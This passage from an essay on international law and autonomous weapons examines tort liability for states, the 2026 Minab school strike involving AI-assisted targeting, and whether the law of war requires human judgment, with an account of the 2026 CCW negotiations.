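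She looks instead to tort law, the part of domestic law that lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries. Criminal law exists to prohibit conduct, while tort law can put a price on activities that are useful but dangerous. She defines "war torts" as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility. In her view, the state should pay because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and can afford full compensation.

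For autonomous weapons she proposes strict liability, under which the state pays for the harm however careful it was. Victims would not have to trace an error through millions of lines of code. States would also have a reason to fly fewer missions near civilians. With the drone that wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in a thousand, a careful state would owe nothing if liability required negligence, however many missions it flew. Under strict liability it would expect to pay for about one attack per thousand missions. The state could reduce what it owed by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

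Crootof's war torts are violations of IHL, so if a reasonable mistake is not a violation, strict liability would not apply in the cases where victims most need it. She says that making states responsible only requires clarifying rules they already accept, but covering these cases would require states to agree to pay for the harm itself, whether or not the attack was lawful. Michael Reisman, a Yale law professor, proposed something close to this in 1997 for all unintended injuries to civilians.

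Crootof thinks states may be more willing to pay than to accept blame. Soon after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States offered to compensate the families. Iran sued it at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996 for $61.8 million without admitting fault. The settlement supports her point, but it also meant the judges never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

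The lack of a court is the largest practical gap in Crootof's plan. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. When she wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Governments may also decline to sue an ally, and victims rarely have the means to sue a foreign state. Crootof proposes a special tribunal with independent lawyers who could bring claims on victims' behalf, but it would need the agreement of the countries most likely to field autonomous weapons, which have the most to lose from it.

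### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed, while Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) reports more than 150 children and over a dozen teachers.

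According to Newsweek, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of these explanations.

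Maven helps staff find and choose targets, but people decide on the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Minab is therefore not the kind of case Beard had in mind, though it raises the same legal questions about the state.

The strike is easy to attribute to the United States because the missile was American. The United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, maintains that a state is not responsible for its soldiers' "private" acts if it trained and supervised them adequately, but this strike was not a private act. Whether it breached the law depends on what the planners could feasibly have checked. If newer images would have shown a school, or if someone had warned the planners, their mistake was hardly reasonable, even if it was honest. The pace of a thousand targets in a day also raises the question of how much verification was possible. That is one target every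 86 seconds on average, though many people worked in parallel, so it is not the time anyone spent on the school.

Pacholska warned in 2022 that the debate over autonomous weapons was distracting lawyers from AI in intelligence work, even though faulty intelligence causes most such incidents. She asked whether wrong information from an AI system should count as a mistake of fact or a technical error. The distinction could matter because lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL. If the wrong information counted as a technical error, a state that had failed to update its files could blame the software.

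The evidence is in an investigation that the US military opened in March into the strike on a school in Iran. Investigators interviewed service members involved, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

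Malik and colleagues argued in October 2026 that legal responsibility between states does not end this secrecy, because a government could keep every record needed to establish its responsibility and show none of them to its parliament or public. They proposed that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, and that the committee be able to question the officials who reviewed the weapon. Of the six oversight bodies they examined, in countries including the United States, Britain and India, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

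Their rule would not have covered Maven, and a notice sent three days after the authorization could have reached Congress after the missile hit the school. A legal deadline for publishing the investigation's findings would be more useful for a strike like Minab.

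## Does the law of war require a human to decide?

Beard's answer to the problem of accountability is to keep a person in the decision (pp. 663–681). If someone in authority has weighed an attack beforehand, a court or an inquiry has a decision to examine. He presents this as something the law already requires in the hardest cases, and he builds the argument on proportionality:

1. Proportionality makes an attacker compare civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit.
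2. Since no formula can make the comparison, lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided.
3. A machine is not a reasonable military commander, however capable it becomes.
4. So when an attack puts civilians at serious risk, a person in authority must judge whether to go ahead.

The phrase in the second premise comes largely from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same attack differently, and it proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard. In the Galić case, the judges asked instead what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. Both standards describe a human being, which supports Beard's argument, but neither the committee nor the judges were considering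 whether anything other than a human could decide.

Beard's third premise covers machines "however capable" because it concerns legal standing. The law places its duties on people, and a machine cannot owe a duty or answer for breaking one. Many critics argue instead that software cannot judge proportionality well enough, but better software could prove that forecast wrong.

### The thirty-casualty rule

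During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the approval of the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike they expected to kill thirty or more civilians. The rule determined who decided, not whether the expected harm was excessive. That depended on the importance of the target, so a strike expected to kill 35 civilians could be lawful and one expected to kill five could be unlawful. Planners could use a computer to estimate the deaths, but a person had to decide whether to approve a strike with a high estimate.

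The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than fifty such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The approvals don't prove that any of the strikes were unlawful, since commanders may have held back the ones they expected him to refuse, but they are a reason not to equate human judgment with restraint. The rule did guarantee that an identifiable person had made each decision.

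Requiring a human decision when expected civilian deaths pass a threshold would not have saved the bus in the earlier hypothetical. The drone mistook the bus for a rocket launcher on a farm road, so its estimate of civilian deaths would have been close to zero and the decision would not have gone to a person. Beard's argument is strongest when the attacker knows that civilians are present and must decide whether the target is worth their lives. The drone's mistake was a failure of distinction. A human check might have helped, but only because a person might have recognized the bus, and a better camera might also have prevented the mistake.

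### Judging before the attack

Beard concedes that international law "does not now demand" a human in charge of every targeting function. Mines, sentry robots and ship defences have long attacked targets that nobody picked out individually. Beard explains that a person supplies the judgment for these weapons in advance, by choosing where to put them and what they may do there. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic on the open sea has in effect judged that anything approaching at the speed of a missile is hostile. The SGR-1 was built to watch a demilitarized zone where few civilians had any reason to be. Nobody can supply that judgment in advance for a weapon that roams across a battlefield, because the officer who launches it has not assessed the places it will reach.

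A better test than mobility is how much the surroundings can change between the judgment and the strike, which depends on time as well as distance. A mine never moves, but the land around it can turn from a front line back into a farm, and mines kill farmers decades after soldiers had good reason to lay them. A drone that searches empty desert for ten minutes moves a great deal but causes little difficulty.

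The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and monitors respect for it, has proposed a limit that addresses part of this problem. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose, and can lose that status before a weapon arrives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The limit would prevent many strikes based on outdated judgments, but not the strike in the hypothetical case, because the drone misidentified a bus as a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

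Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, had already argued that people could make even the proportionality judgment in advance. Operators could assign each type of target a maximum level of civilian harm, set it cautiously, and adjust it as the campaign went on. The weapon would compare its estimate of the harm with that maximum. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage, so their scheme still relied on people to make that assessment.

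This is a serious reply to Beard because it keeps the human valuation that the comparison needs and differs only on when someone must make it. Its weakness is that a ceiling set in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. A launcher about to fire on a town justifies more risk to civilians than the same launcher with empty tubes. A very low ceiling would prevent most unlawful strikes but also rule out some lawful ones. Alternatively, the drone could attack below the ceiling and refer everything above it to a person, much as the 2003 rule required human commanders to do. Beard could accept that design if the drone held its fire whenever it lost its radio link.

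### From a standard to a duty

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Asking what a reasonable commander would have decided is a way to evaluate an attack, and it doesn't obviously settle who must make the decision. A court could apply the same test to a strike that software chose. Judges in negligence cases ask how a reasonable driver would have behaved, but driverless cars are not illegal just because judges use that test. In the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, states explicitly required every moving vehicle to have a driver. The parties later added an article to accommodate automated driving, which took effect in 2022. No general treaty on IHL has a comparable provision about weapons.

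Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, argues that the law of war does not require a human to decide. He examined the views of scholars and campaign groups but focused on those of states, many of which had explained their positions in talks under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. He found no consensus on the legal role of human decisions, and inferred that an attack can be lawful today even if no person chose the target. He also wants states to keep developing the weapons, which he thinks could comply with the law better than people do and protect civilians in new ways.

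Beard can answer that he doesn't need a new consensus, because an existing rule already supports much of his position. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, and not to launch one if they expect excessive civilian harm. A person must therefore estimate the harm before the attack. Jensen's survey is evidence against a separate rule that a human must approve every target, but it doesn't show that an army may launch an attack whose effects nobody has assessed.

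States and the ICRC have since argued along similar lines. An automatically generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a debate in Geneva in early September. The British delegate said that the Protocol requires judgments about expected effects and military advantage, which armed forces then put into practice through measures of control. The ICRC said that existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

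That supports a narrower requirement than Beard's. The people who "decide upon an attack" may do so hours before the strike, as long as they can foresee its effects well enough. Whether someone must look again when the drone finds a target depends on the duty to call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If nobody is watching, this can't become apparent to anyone. A lawyer could conclude that the attacker then has no duty to call off the attack, or that an army may not arrange its attacks so that it never finds out. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because under the first an attacker could escape the duty by not watching.

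States resist including that reading in a text. One proposal at the September meeting would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for missile defence, which Beard's account of advance judgment already covers, but much less persuasive for a drone that spends an hour searching farmland with a working video link.

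### Could state practice create the rule?

Beard also suggests that the restrictions militaries place on their autonomous weapons might become customary law. For that to happen, states must both follow the restrictions in practice and believe that the law requires them to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A government that restrains itself only out of caution does not meet the second requirement.

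Beard's best evidence in 2014 was the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2012 text required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It approved some uses in advance, including supervised systems that defend staffed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Senior officials had to approve most other autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive closely matches Beard's account because the pre-approved weapons are mostly those whose surroundings a person can assess in advance.

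But the directive is a policy, which the Pentagon can change, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. Senior reviewers also judge a weapon, while Beard's argument is about the judgment behind a particular attack. An official may approve the drone years before anyone sends it to search the road that the bus is on.

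The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It kept the phrase about human judgment and the two rounds of review, and added its ethical principles for AI. It also expanded the pre-approved uses to include supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment such as incoming drones. This modest change weakens the link between pre-approved uses and fixed or staffed positions, and allows slightly more autonomy. If practice were becoming a rule that limits autonomy, one would expect the pre-approved uses to shrink.

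Battlefield practice is harder to interpret. A Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026 described mounting concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Many such weapons need a person to choose the target, so their use is compatible with Beard's rule. But in June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If that is right, at least one major military power is not exercising the restraint needed for a customary rule to exist.

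Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The remarks matter politically because both countries are leading military powers, but neither government described human involvement as an existing legal duty. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a drone.

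### "Control and human judgment"

A text adopted by consensus among states on 4 September 2026 is better evidence for Beard. The group of experts under the Convention on Conventional Weapons had spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Jensen found no consensus on this point in 2020, so the statement is a change.

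States agreed more on the wording than on its meaning. The draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the chair had proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Greece accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Israel welcomed it for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the old phrase led readers to infer continuous human control over the system. Israel said people might exercise their judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, or the planning and activation of a mission.

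If design alone were enough, an engineer could satisfy the requirement years before a war. Beard's idea would then lose most of its meaning, because the engineer would know nothing about the attack. The ICRC's approach is closer to Beard's because it ties human control to the effects of a specific attack.

The drafting history also leaves open whether the requirement is old law or new. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* records that the chair had moved the phrase from a list of existing IHL duties to a list of measures specific to these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that accepting the text's obligations did not mean acknowledging them as settled customary law. Turkey's first point is compatible with Beard, who finds the requirement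 in existing law, but its second counts directly against using the text as proof of customary law.

Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the report before its adoption. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, although a commander cannot judge an attack in advance without knowing roughly how the weapon will behave. US and Russian diplomats also removed human review of targets selected by AI, according to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) attributes the account of the removed safeguards to The Washington Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the talks.

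### The November conference

In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries then voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The next step was up to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

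But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a supporter of a treaty describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left its legal force undecided.

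The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The mandate keeps the subject under discussion and may still lead to a binding protocol, but it doesn't say whether a person must decide on an attack, and Russia can block any text that does. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control important for compliance with IHL but said that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.
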